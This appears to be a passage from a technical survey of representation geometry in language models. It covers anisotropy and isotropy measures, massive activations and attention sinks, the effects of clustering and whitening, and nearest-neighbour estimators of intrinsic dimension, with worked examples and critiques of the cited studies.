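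Training also didn't produce the steady decline in isotropy that a constant drift would suggest. The 70-million-parameter model's output table became much less isotropic at first and then recovered, but about a third of the way through training it began a decline that left it almost completely anisotropic. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's isotropy score fell gradually and levelled off at about 0.77. Machina and Mercer point out that when the final vectors point in many directions, their pushes can cancel, as the pushes partly did in the two-vector example. Once the vectors share a direction, their pushes reinforce each other. This could explain why the smaller model's decline accelerated, but not why it began.

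Falcon-7B is a separate exception to the common-shift account. Subtracting the mean from its output table did not significantly improve the table's score, so a shared offset cannot be the main source of the table's anisotropy.

### Frequent tokens and tangent directions

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that word frequency and the local shape of the data together bias training towards a few directions. They first measured the distance of each row of the input embedding table from its average position across checkpoints, leaving out the earliest phase of training. In two families of decoders, Pythia and SmolLM2, this distance was smaller for frequent tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency.

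The result was weaker for EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder. The correlation was about −0.2 in the 210-million-parameter version and 0.1, the wrong sign, in the 610-million version. Bernas and colleagues regard this as a weaker form of the same pattern, because the smallest and largest distances still shifted slightly in the expected direction. They suggest the pattern may be weaker because EuroBERT learns by filling in hidden tokens, with half of the tokens hidden, and because its training data balance the languages, which makes frequent tokens less dominant.

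The theory then assumes that the embeddings near a given token lie close to a smooth curved surface. The tangent directions lie in the flat space that touches the surface at that token, and the normal directions are perpendicular to it. The data appear flatter when the points are closer to the token. On a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along the curve takes a point about 0.1 in the tangent direction but only 0.005 in the normal direction. Moving 0.01 takes it about 0.01 in the tangent direction and 0.00005 in the normal direction.

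This affects learning because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of inputs and output errors. Once the average input is subtracted, input directions that hardly vary can therefore produce only small gradients. On this account, the model learns the tangent directions first, later layers begin to depend on them, and gradients then concentrate on them even more. The mathematics supports this account but doesn't prove it, because it compares only upper limits on the gradients in the two kinds of direction, and the actual tangent gradient could be far below its limit.

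The link to contextual embeddings is also uncertain. Even if a token's row moves little during training, its vector may still vary a lot between sentences. Ethayarajh found that very frequent words had some of the most context-dependent vectors, which is the opposite of what the theory requires in deeper layers.

Bernas and colleagues tested the prediction about gradients on ten encoders and decoders. For each selected token and layer, they applied PCA to activations from early in training and used the leading components as a substitute for the tangent directions. They compared the gradient along these directions with the gradient along the same number of perpendicular ones. The table gives results for the input to the middle layer, in the first and last 30% of training. The ratio compares squared gradients, and the last two columns show how much the gradients' IsoScore\* rose after the researchers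 removed the tangent directions.

| Model | Type | Ratio, early | Ratio, late | Isotropy gain, early | Isotropy gain, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT-610m | Encoder | 21 | 2.3 | 24% | 1.8% |
| ModernCamemBERT | Encoder | 66 | 337 | 37% | 190% |
| OLMo-1B | Decoder | 59 | 22 | 16% | 2.3% |

Removing the same number of perpendicular directions changed the IsoScore\* by less than 0.4% in all these cases. Bernas and colleagues conclude that encoders follow the pattern more weakly than decoders. ModernCamemBERT doesn't fit that conclusion, so the weaker effect may be specific to EuroBERT.

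These tests can't distinguish the tangent account from a simpler one. PCA selects the directions in which activations vary most, and the gradients in the test are sums of products with those same activations, so the gradients would tend to be larger along the leading components even if the data were not curved. The isotropy columns also give the isotropy of the gradients, not of the embeddings. The calculation subtracts the mean activation, so it doesn't address the shared offset that causes high average cosines.

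Bernas and colleagues assume smoothness only in small neighbourhoods, citing evidence that token embeddings as a whole don't form a smooth surface. They expect the mechanism to apply mainly early in training, and it could weaken later as the loss reshapes the embeddings.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

A massive activation is a coordinate value at least a thousand times larger than typical values. In decoders, massive activations usually occur on the first token of a text. This token is often also an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

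One such token can dominate the spectrum of a whole text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that the top component's share is at least M / (M + R), where M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. This bound applies when the calculation includes the first token and doesn't subtract the mean. Suppose a text has 1,000 other tokens with vectors of length 1. A first token of length 10 guarantees a share of only 9%, but one of length 100 guarantees 91%, and one of length 1,000 guarantees 99.9%. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M and Llama 3 8B, the measured share was close to the bound.

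An experiment on Llama 3 8B suggests that massive activations help cause low spectral entropy and attention sinks. Removing the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token kept that token's vector within twice the length of the others. The entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia, massive activations, low entropy and sinks emerged together around step 1,000 of 143,000, long before the output table of the 70-million-parameter model began its final decline.

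Two papers from 2026 disagree on how closely sinks depend on massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces both to one layer that amplifies the first token's vector until it is nearly the same for every text. That token's keys then become nearly the same too, and later layers develop sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) attributes the overlap largely to the pre-norm design of modern Transformers, which normalizes the input to each attention and feed-forward step but not the residual stream. When Sun and colleagues removed this design, massive activations and sinks no longer occurred together. The first paper's account may therefore hold only for pre-norm models. Massive activations affect the spectrum more directly than sinks do, because a sink is a pattern in the attention weights and not in the embeddings.

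How much of the anisotropy massive activations explain depends on how anisotropy is measured. If the sample includes the first token, they account for nearly all of the top component's share in the middle layers of many decoders. This fits the results of Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024). *The Shape of Learning* found that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of decoders and varies less across the layers of encoders.

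The position of the massive activation may also explain why Li and Subramani counted many components in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B but only one in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Llama's input normally starts with a special marker, which a sample of word vectors would leave out. GPT-2 and Pythia normally have no such marker, so the first word can carry the massive activation.

Massive activations on the first token explain much less of the average cosine. Cosine similarity ignores length, and in a text of 1,000 tokens only 0.2% of token pairs include the first token. In GPT-2's middle layers, the average cosine was still 0.62 when first-position tokens were excluded. Attention sinks could create a shared offset, because every token that attends to the first token receives the same vector from it. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes these vectors as close to zero, so the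 offset should be small.

The last layer also needs a different explanation. In the models the paper examined, the first token's vector was over a thousand times longer than the others in the middle layers, but less than ten times longer by the end. But GPT-2's average cosine is highest in its last layer. The rare-token account is more plausible there because GPT-2 ties its input and output embedding tables, although it doesn't explain why one coordinate contributes most of the average.

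## Clusters, local isotropy and the effects of enforcing isotropy

A set of embeddings can be anisotropic because it consists of several separate groups, even if the vectors within each group spread equally in every direction. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds in the embeddings of models such as BERT, and concluded that isotropy exists locally even though the vectors as a whole fall within a narrow cone. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) describes these clusters and manifolds as reflecting word frequency.

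### Variance within and between clusters

If we divide a cloud into K clusters, its covariance matrix is an exact sum of two parts:

total covariance = within-cluster covariance + between-cluster covariance

By the law of total covariance, the covariance of the whole cloud is the sum of a within-cluster part and a between-cluster part. The within-cluster part is the average of the clusters' own covariance matrices, weighted by their shares of the points. The between-cluster part is the covariance the cloud would have if every point sat at the centre of its cluster. Two centres lie on a line and three lie in a plane, so K centres can add between-cluster variance in at most K − 1 directions.

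Suppose a cloud in 768 dimensions consists of two equal-sized clusters centred at +20 and −20 on the first axis, each with a variance of 1 in every direction. The between-cluster variance is 400 along that axis and 0 along the others. The whole cloud therefore has one eigenvalue of 401 and 767 eigenvalues of 1. Its top component accounts for 34% of the variance, its participation ratio is 8.4 and its IsoScore is 0.01. Subtracting each cluster's mean from its points makes every eigenvalue 1 and raises the IsoScore to 1.

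The four-point cloud used earlier shows that this doesn't always work. Its natural clusters are (2, 1) with (1, 2), and (−1, −2) with (−2, −1). The cluster centres lie on the diagonal, so the variance of 4.5 along (1, 1) is all between clusters, and the variance of 0.5 along (1, −1) is all within them. Subtracting the cluster means leaves every point on a single line, and the IsoScore falls from 0.22 to 0. Local isotropy therefore depends on the variance within clusters, which researchers have to measure separately.

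### Why centred clusters have a cosine near zero

Cai and colleagues' test subtracts each cluster's mean and recalculates the average cosine similarity. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) repeated it on embeddings of 2,168 invoices. They used SBERT, a small model trained to embed whole sentences, and DeBERTa, a general encoder whose token vectors they averaged. They grouped the invoices by accounting category and also with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. They chose K using the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

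| Model | Grouping | Cosine within groups | After centring | Cosine between groups | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 12 categories | 0.478 | 0.003 | 0.249 | 0.000 |
| SBERT | 59 k-means clusters | 0.708 | −0.015 | 0.265 | 0.000 |
| DeBERTa | 12 categories | 0.938 | 0.013 | 0.930 | 0.009 |
| DeBERTa | 2 k-means clusters | 0.942 | 0.002 | 0.841 | 0.001 |

Ceccherini and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic within clusters. However, subtracting the mean nearly guarantees the small average cosines behind this conclusion, whatever the shape of the clusters. The vectors of a centred cluster sum to zero, so their average dot product with those of any other cluster is exactly zero. Within a centred cluster of n vectors of equal length, the average cosine between different vectors is −1/(n − 1). SBERT's 59 clusters have about 37 invoices each,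 which would give roughly −0.03.

The same argument applies to any grouping, even a random one, so it is unsurprising that centring by category gives similar results to centring by k-means cluster. This similarity doesn't support Ceccherini and colleagues' suggestion that both groupings cause the anisotropy. DeBERTa's results also make local isotropy doubtful. Seven principal components hold 80% of its variance, and centring two clusters separately can remove variance along only one direction. Unless that direction holds nearly all of the 80%, the variance within the centred clusters must still be very uneven.

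Even with a better measure of isotropy, k-means could still produce isotropic pieces from a cloud that has no clusters. Points spread evenly over a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide have a hundred times as much variance along its length as across it. Dividing the rectangle into ten squares gives ten isotropic pieces, although there are no gaps between them.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) tested local isotropy with the partition-function score, which is sensitive to uneven variance and equals 1 when isotropy is perfect. They used k-means to cluster token embeddings from a sentence-similarity dataset and centred each cluster.

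| Model | Original | Centred as a whole | 3 clusters | 9 clusters | 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| BERT | 0.00005 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.131 | 0.262 |
| RoBERTa | 0.000003 | 0.015 | 0.290 | 0.545 | 0.603 |

BERT and RoBERTa become much more isotropic as the number of clusters grows. Rajaee and Pilehvar call them almost isotropic, which is generous for BERT, whose isotropy score is 0.262. GPT-2 stays extremely anisotropic, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect that the cosine measure explains the disagreement. In their plot of GPT-2's centred clusters, the points lie along a horizontal line, which is highly anisotropic but has an average cosine near zero.

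But scale also affects the partition-function score, which for centred, normally distributed vectors equals exp(−½ × (largest variance − smallest variance)). If those variances were 1,000 and 800, the score would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, even though they differ by only a fifth. GPT-2's vectors are further apart than BERT's. In Rajaee and Pilehvar's sample of verbs, two occurrences of a verb with the same tense and meaning are on average 48.8 apart in GPT-2 and 13.4 apart in BERT. Enlarging BERT's clusters by that ratio would lower its score from 0.262 to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸. That is still far above GPT-2's score, so scale explains only part of the difference.

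A small group of unusual tokens probably explains more of the anisotropy. Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026), in *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, grouped the tokens of an English treebank by position, length, part of speech and place in the dependency tree, and compared the groups in BERT and GPT-2. They attribute GPT-2's stronger anisotropy to a compact cluster of sentence-initial tokens. They also found that, in both models, nouns, verbs and other open-class words occupy more isotropic and higher-dimensional regions than short function words.

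The covariance formula shows how a small cluster can have such an effect. If a share w of the points lies in one cluster and the rest in another, with centres a distance Δ apart, the between-cluster variance is w(1 − w)Δ². In the earlier example of massive activations, w = 0.01 and Δ = 8,000.

Rajaee and Pilehvar's results partly fit this explanation. GPT-2's score improves most by far between one cluster and three, as it would if k-means put the sentence-initial tokens in their own cluster. The explanation also fits GPT-2's original score on the verb sample, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same as BERT's, because verbs seldom begin a sentence. But separating one compact group should have raised the score for the rest of the cloud far above 10⁻⁴¹. GPT-2's high-variance outlier coordinates may account for the remaining anisotropy.

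The dispute also mainly concerns the smaller versions of GPT-2. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) compared the token embeddings of the sentence "Cambridge is a beautiful city." in four sizes of the model. The cosines between them were above 0.90 in the small and medium versions, but in the large and XL versions the embeddings pointed in many directions. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one sentence and cosines mostly reflect the shared offset. However, Li and Subramani's component counts for the last layer suggest the same pattern, since they are far higher for GPT-2 XL than for GPT-2 Small.

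### Removing the dominant directions of each cluster

Rajaee and Pilehvar adapted Mu and Viswanath's correction for static embeddings to contextual ones. They divided the embeddings into clusters, centred each cluster and removed its top principal components. They then correlated the similarity of sentence embeddings with human ratings. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100, on the STS Benchmark, a standard set of rated sentence pairs.

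| Model | Original | Top components of the whole cloud removed | Top components of each cluster removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| BERT-base | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the older, global method. Clusters add 6.6 points for GPT-2 but about one point or less for the other two models. Rajaee and Pilehvar trained a small network on BERT's frozen embeddings for six classification tasks. The average score rose from 61.2 to 62.1 with the global method and to 63.2 with clusters.

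The removed directions carry grammatical information, which suggests an explanation largely unrelated to isotropy. Many clusters consist of punctuation marks or common words such as "the" and "of", and the dominant directions of these clusters reflect sentence structure. For example, "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." describe different events but have almost the same structure, so their full stops get similar vectors. After Rajaee and Pilehvar removed these directions, the nearest neighbours of such tokens came less often from sentences with the same structure.

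For verbs, the dominant directions reflect tense. In BERT, before the correction, two occurrences of a verb with the same tense but different meanings were 14.2 apart on average, and two with the same meaning but different tenses were 14.9 apart. After it, the distances were 10.5 and 10.3, so a difference in meaning now separated occurrences slightly more than a difference in tense. Human ratings of sentence similarity depend mainly on meaning, so discarding tense and sentence structure should help predict them even if isotropy has no value in itself. Performance would presumably get worse on a task that depended on tense.

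In a separate study, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found that fine-tuning a model on a task does not necessarily make its embeddings more isotropic. Fine-tuning can, however, change the dominant directions so that they carry linguistic knowledge the task needs, in which case removing them no longer helps.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales the principal components instead of removing them. It divides a vector's coordinate along each component by the standard deviation along that component, so every direction has variance 1. Applying it to all components of a centred cloud gives an IsoScore of exactly 1.

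In the four-point cloud, whitening moves the points to the corners of a square. Before whitening, (2, 1) is 1.4 from the other point in its cluster and at least 4.2 from the points in the other cluster. After whitening, it is 2 from the other point in its cluster and 2 from one of the points in the other cluster, so the clusters can no longer be identified from distances. A straight line can still separate the clusters, because whitening is an invertible linear map. Whitening can therefore help or harm methods that compare distances, depending on whether the high-variance directions are useful for the task.

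Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, tested how well k-means recovers the topics of documents from BERT and RoBERTa embeddings. They used five collections with 3 to 14 topics each, and compared the original embeddings with three versions reduced to ten dimensions:

- ordinary PCA, which lowered isotropy and left the results about the same;
- whitened PCA, which greatly raised isotropy and improved the results;
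- UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, which usually lowered isotropy but gave the best results.

UMAP's results contradict the idea that isotropy helps, which whitening's results alone would have suggested. Across all 80 combinations of model, layer choice, collection and transformation, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality lay between −0.15 and 0.07. These correlations are weaker evidence than the direct comparison of methods, because they pool collections of very different difficulty, and pooling can hide a relationship within each collection. Ait-Saada and Nadif also ran a version of k-means that uses only the angles between vectors and should therefore be harmed most by a narrow cone. Lower isotropy barely affected its results either.

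### Whether isotropy conflicts with classification

Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, make a stronger claim, that a cloud cannot have well-defined clusters and also be isotropic. Their argument compares what the silhouette score and IsoScore reward. A high silhouette score requires large distances between clusters and small distances within them. IsoScore rises with the cosine between the list of variances v₁, …, v_D and the list (1, …, 1):

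cosine = (v₁ + … + v_D) / (√D · ‖v‖)

Mickus and Attieh then drop the denominator. The sum of the variances is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points, so they conclude that maximizing isotropy means maximizing every distance, including those within clusters. They extend the argument to linear classifiers, for which the best embeddings would collapse each class to a single point.

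The step that drops the denominator is invalid. Doubling every vector quadruples the sum of the variances but leaves the cosine and IsoScore unchanged, because ‖v‖ quadruples too. A two-dimensional counterexample is three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shrunk to a point. The silhouette score is perfect, but the variance is equal in every direction.

If K clusters collapse to points, they vary along at most K − 1 directions, so the participation ratio cannot exceed K − 1 and IsoScore cannot exceed (K − 2) / (D − 1). With two classes IsoScore must be 0, and with ten classes in 768 dimensions it is at most about 0.01. With 769 or more classes, the bound no longer restricts IsoScore. The claimed conflict is therefore real for tasks with few labels, such as deciding whether a review is positive, but it does not apply to predicting the next token from a vocabulary of tens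 of thousands.

Even with two classes, linear classification doesn't require collapsed clusters. Suppose the variance within each class is 0.1 along one axis and 1 along the other 767, and the class centres lie at ±0.95 on the first axis. The between-class variance on that axis is 0.9, so the whole cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction and an IsoScore of 1. Each centre is three standard deviations from the midpoint, so if the classes are normally distributed, a threshold at zero classifies 99.9% of the points correctly. Strict isotropy is therefore compatible with nearly perfect linear classification. However, distances don't reveal the clusters in this example, and the silhouette score is close to 0, because the other 767 directions dominate the distances.

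Mickus and Attieh tested their argument by adjusting embeddings directly to suit a linear classifier. They used SBERT embeddings for two sentence tasks and word2vec for two word tasks. Over 1,000 training steps, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. This confirms that such training tends to make embeddings less isotropic, as the limit of K − 1 directions would predict when labels are few, but it doesn't show that classification requires anisotropy. They used no held-out data, and they acknowledge that isotropy could still be a sensible way to stop embeddings from fitting one set of labels too closely.

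They suggest that isotropy is more useful when a task needs graded rankings. Tight clusters cause abrupt jumps in cosine similarity, and clusters that separate languages make it harder to match texts across languages. They cite studies of cross-lingual tasks and document retrieval in which more isotropic embeddings worked better.

### Changing isotropy during training

Most experiments that change isotropy during training have found no benefit from raising it. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods of raising it. Gao and colleagues' cosine penalty pushes the rows of the output table apart. Spectrum control makes the singular values of that table decay more slowly. The flow method learns an invertible nonlinear map from the embeddings to an isotropic normal distribution.

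On nine language-understanding tasks with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, only two results were significantly better than the unmodified models' results. Spectrum control sometimes prevented learning. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, BERT's score fell from 53 to 0 because the model always gave the same answer. In translation from English to Romanian, spectrum control raised an isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00 but lowered translation quality from 26.2 to 22.9 BLEU. From German to English, quality fell from 22.8 to 16.3. In summarization, the loss was less than one point.

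Ding and colleagues advise against isotropy calibration, suggesting it is unnecessary because Transformer embeddings are already locally isotropic. Their results support the advice better than the explanation. In translation, the cosine penalty left both isotropy and quality almost unchanged, so that experiment did not test whether isotropy matters there. Spectrum control did change isotropy, but it also forced a trained model's output table towards a prescribed set of singular values, which could do harm for reasons unrelated to isotropy. The gain that Gao and colleagues reported for the cosine penalty came from a translation model trained from scratch.

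*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* introduces I-STAR, which adds IsoScore\* to the training loss with a positive or negative weight to raise or lower isotropy during fine-tuning. To stabilize IsoScore\*, I-STAR uses the covariance of a larger sample of 250,000 token vectors, recalculated after every pass through the data. Across three language models and nine tasks, lowering isotropy tended to improve performance, and raising it reduced performance in nearly all cases.

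This is the most direct evidence against the idea that isotropy is generally desirable, but it is unclear whether I-STAR changes the isotropy of individual layers. It calculates one isotropy score from the token vectors of all layers together. By the law of total covariance, differences between the layers' means then add to the variance, as they would for clusters. A model could therefore lower the score by moving these means further apart, without changing the shape of any one layer's embeddings. The results don't establish that each layer works better when its own embeddings are less isotropic.

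### Text embeddings in 2025 and 2026

Many recent embedding models take an instruction along with the text, so the same text can get different vectors for different tasks. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for several kinds of task. The table gives the IsoScores for five models.

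| Instruction | gte-Qwen2 | E5-mistral | SFR-2 | mE5-large | Nomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.156 |
| Clustering | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| Retrieval, search query | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.175 | 0.211 |
| Retrieval, document | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.075 | 0.193 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.140 | 0.213 |

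In every model, the embeddings are less isotropic with a classification or clustering instruction than with one for retrieval or similarity. For gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 coordinates, the scores correspond to participation ratios of about 20 for classification and 280 for similarity. The texts and the model are the same, so the instruction alone causes the difference. The difference fits both the mathematical limit for tasks with few labels and Mickus and Attieh's suggestion about graded rankings.

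Tsukagoshi and Sasano also tried keeping only the first coordinates of each vector. gte-Qwen2 lost very little on classification with eight coordinates, about 0.8 points on clustering with 128, and about 1.5 points on retrieval with 512. Choosing the coordinates at random gave similar trends. This makes sense if most of the variance lies in a few directions that mix many coordinates. If the vectors lay exactly in a 20-dimensional subspace, for example, almost any 20 coordinates would determine the rest.

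However, low isotropy is not an advantage for classification in every comparison. When Ceccherini and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings of their invoices, SBERT clearly outperformed DeBERTa, although its embeddings were much less concentrated, needing 61 components for 80% of the variance where DeBERTa's averaged vectors needed seven. Isotropy may not be the reason, because SBERT had been trained to embed whole sentences and DeBERTa had not. But embeddings can also be concentrated in directions unrelated to the labels. When they used DeBERTa's summary token instead of the average, a single component held 80% of the variance, and it mostly reflected vector length.

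For similarity scores, it may be enough to correct the cosines without changing the embeddings. *Calibrated Similarity For Reliable Geometric Analysis Of Embedding Spaces* (Tacheny, 2026) reports that ranking pairs of texts by raw cosine largely agrees with human rankings, but that the cosines fall in a narrow band of high values even when the texts are unrelated. Tacheny converts cosines into values that match human ratings with isotonic regression, which fits a function that never decreases. Because such a function cannot reverse the order of two pairs, it can correct the inflated values that a shared offset causes, but not the misordered pairs that Parupudi found in models with a dominant coordinate.

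## How intrinsic dimension is estimated from distances between neighbours

Most estimators of intrinsic dimension (ID in the formulas below) work on small neighbourhoods, where even a curved surface is nearly flat. They use the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours to measure how fast the number of points within a distance r grows with r. That number should be roughly proportional to r to the power ID.

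### The ratio of two distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced TwoNN, which needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours. Suppose the data have constant density out to the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. For any number μ above 1, the smaller ball of radius r₂/μ fills a share μ^(−ID) of that volume. This share is therefore the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ, and the ratio has the distribution function

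F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−ID)

The ratio of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the density of the points. If the points were packed twice as closely, both distances would halve and their ratio would stay the same. Half of all ratios should exceed 2^(1/ID), where ID is the intrinsic dimension. This value is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away in high dimensions.

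It also follows that the natural logarithm of the ratio has an exponential distribution with mean 1/ID. The maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is the reciprocal of the average logarithm:

ID ≈ N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

If five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.08, 1.10, 1.12 and 1.20, the logarithms are 0.049, 0.077, 0.095, 0.113 and 0.182. They add up to 0.517, so the estimate is 5 / 0.517, or about 9.7. An unbiased version replaces N with N − 1 and gives 7.7. The difference is negligible with thousands of points, but five are far too few for a useful estimate. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) derive a variance formula in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that gives a standard error of ID / √(N − 2) if the ratios are independent. That is 58% of the true value for five points and 1% for 10,000.

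The largest ratios strongly affect the estimate. In the example, the ratio of 1.20 contributes 35% of the sum. Very large ratios often come from sparse regions, where the density is not constant out to the second neighbour, so Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10%. They then plot −log(1 − F) against log μ for the remaining points and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate. With 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, discarding the largest ratios changed the estimate from 6 to 22. For points spread evenly in a 14-dimensional cube without edges, the estimate only changed from 14.1 to 13.9.

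### Using more neighbours

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, had already derived an estimator that uses the distances to a point's k nearest neighbours:

ID at one point ≈ (k − 1) / [log(r_k/r₁) + log(r_k/r₂) + … + log(r_k/r_(k−1))]

With k = 2 neighbours, the Levina-Bickel estimate is 1 / log(r₂/r₁), which is TwoNN applied to a single point. Using more neighbours reduces the random error, but the density must then be constant over a larger region. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all points and over values of k from 10 to 20. Averaging over all points assumes that they come from a single surface.

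The type of average matters when k is small. For the five ratios above, the individual estimates range from 5.5 to 20.5, and their ordinary mean is 11.7. In 2005, MacKay and Ghahramani proposed averaging the reciprocals of the estimates and inverting the result, which gives the harmonic mean. For k = 2, the harmonic mean is the TwoNN estimate, which is 9.7 here. The ordinary mean is higher because points whose two nearest neighbours are at nearly equal distances produce very large individual estimates.

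*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRIDE, which measures dimension at a larger scale by comparing the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 100th and 200th. The ball reaching the 200th neighbour contains twice as many points as the ball reaching the 100th, so at constant density it should have about twice the volume and a radius about 2^(1/ID) times as large. Denti and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the ratio of the two distances for any pair of neighbours and find the most likely dimension numerically. With the first and second neighbours, the method reduces to TwoNN. Using distant neighbours requires the surface to be nearly flat and the density nearly constant over a much wider region.

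### Estimates for individual tokens

*Less is More* (2025) samples up to 60,000 contextual token embeddings, finds the 128 nearest neighbours of each, and runs TwoNN separately within each set of neighbours. The estimated dimension can therefore vary from place to place, and it varied widely between tokens. The paper interprets this spread as a sign that the embeddings form several regions with different geometry. Some spread would appear even on a single uniform surface, because an estimate from 128 ratios has a random error of about 9%.

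Cutting out a neighbourhood also creates an artificial edge. In ten dimensions, 65% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost tenth of its radius, so most of the 128 points are close to that edge. As a ball around such a point grows, more of it falls outside the data. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than it would without the edge, which lowers the estimate. Levina and Bickel also treat edges as a source of underestimation, but Facco and colleagues report an overestimate for solid cubes, which is hard to reconcile with this argument.

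Local PCA estimates dimension by counting principal components instead of comparing distances. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of each row in a static embedding table and counted the components needed to explain 95% of their variance. This method assumes that the neighbourhood is nearly flat, and the result depends on both the neighbourhood size and the variance cut-off. For points spread evenly along a quarter of a circle, one component explains 96% of the variance, so the count is 1 at a 95% cut-off and 2 at 99%. Widening the neighbourhood to half a circle raises the count to 2 at the 95% cut-off and leaves it at 2 at 99%.

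The counts reported by Lee and colleagues offer little support for their conclusion that token embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. The tokens they list from GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 coordinates, have counts from 508 to 635. Random points from an isotropic Gaussian cloud, which has no low-dimensional structure, had a count of 611, so the lowest token count is only 17% below the cloud's. The cloud's count is far below 1,024 partly because 1,200 points are too few to measure the variance in so many directions. Lee and colleagues caution that the absolute values depend on the settings, and they mainly use the counts to compare tokens. Tokens with lower counts tended to have neighbours with related meanings, such as other numbers or other police organizations.

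### Noise and the choice of scale

Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on how far apart neighbouring points are. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added a little noise in 20 other directions. In random subsets of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far enough apart for the noise not to matter, and TwoNN gave an estimate of 2. In larger subsets, neighbours were closer together and the estimate rose. A larger sample can therefore move the estimate away from the dimension of interest. Facco and colleagues recommend computing the estimate for subsets of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes where it stays constant.

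Denti and colleagues compared this approach with GRIDE on 5,000 points from a noisy spiral, whose true dimension without the noise is 1.

| Method | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, 0.1% of the points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 2 and 4 | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 100 and 200 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
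| GRIDE, neighbours 250 and 500 | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 750 and 1,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

GRIDE gives the right dimension without discarding points, but only with neighbourhoods that contain 30% of the data. Its estimates in the table also keep falling, so a researcher who didn't know the true dimension would have little reason to stop at 1. The narrow intervals don't help in choosing a scale, because they cover random error at a given scale and not the error from choosing the wrong one. For example, the interval around 1.56 is extremely narrow but excludes the true value.

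If neighbourhoods are very large, curvature can make the surface seem to have extra dimensions. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) introduces ABIDE, a method that chooses a neighbourhood size for each point. ABIDE starts from the TwoNN estimate and enlarges each neighbourhood until a statistical test detects a change in density. It then re-estimates the dimension from these neighbourhoods and repeats the process, because the density test depends on the dimension. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimate fell from 15.2 with TwoNN to 13.5 with ABIDE.

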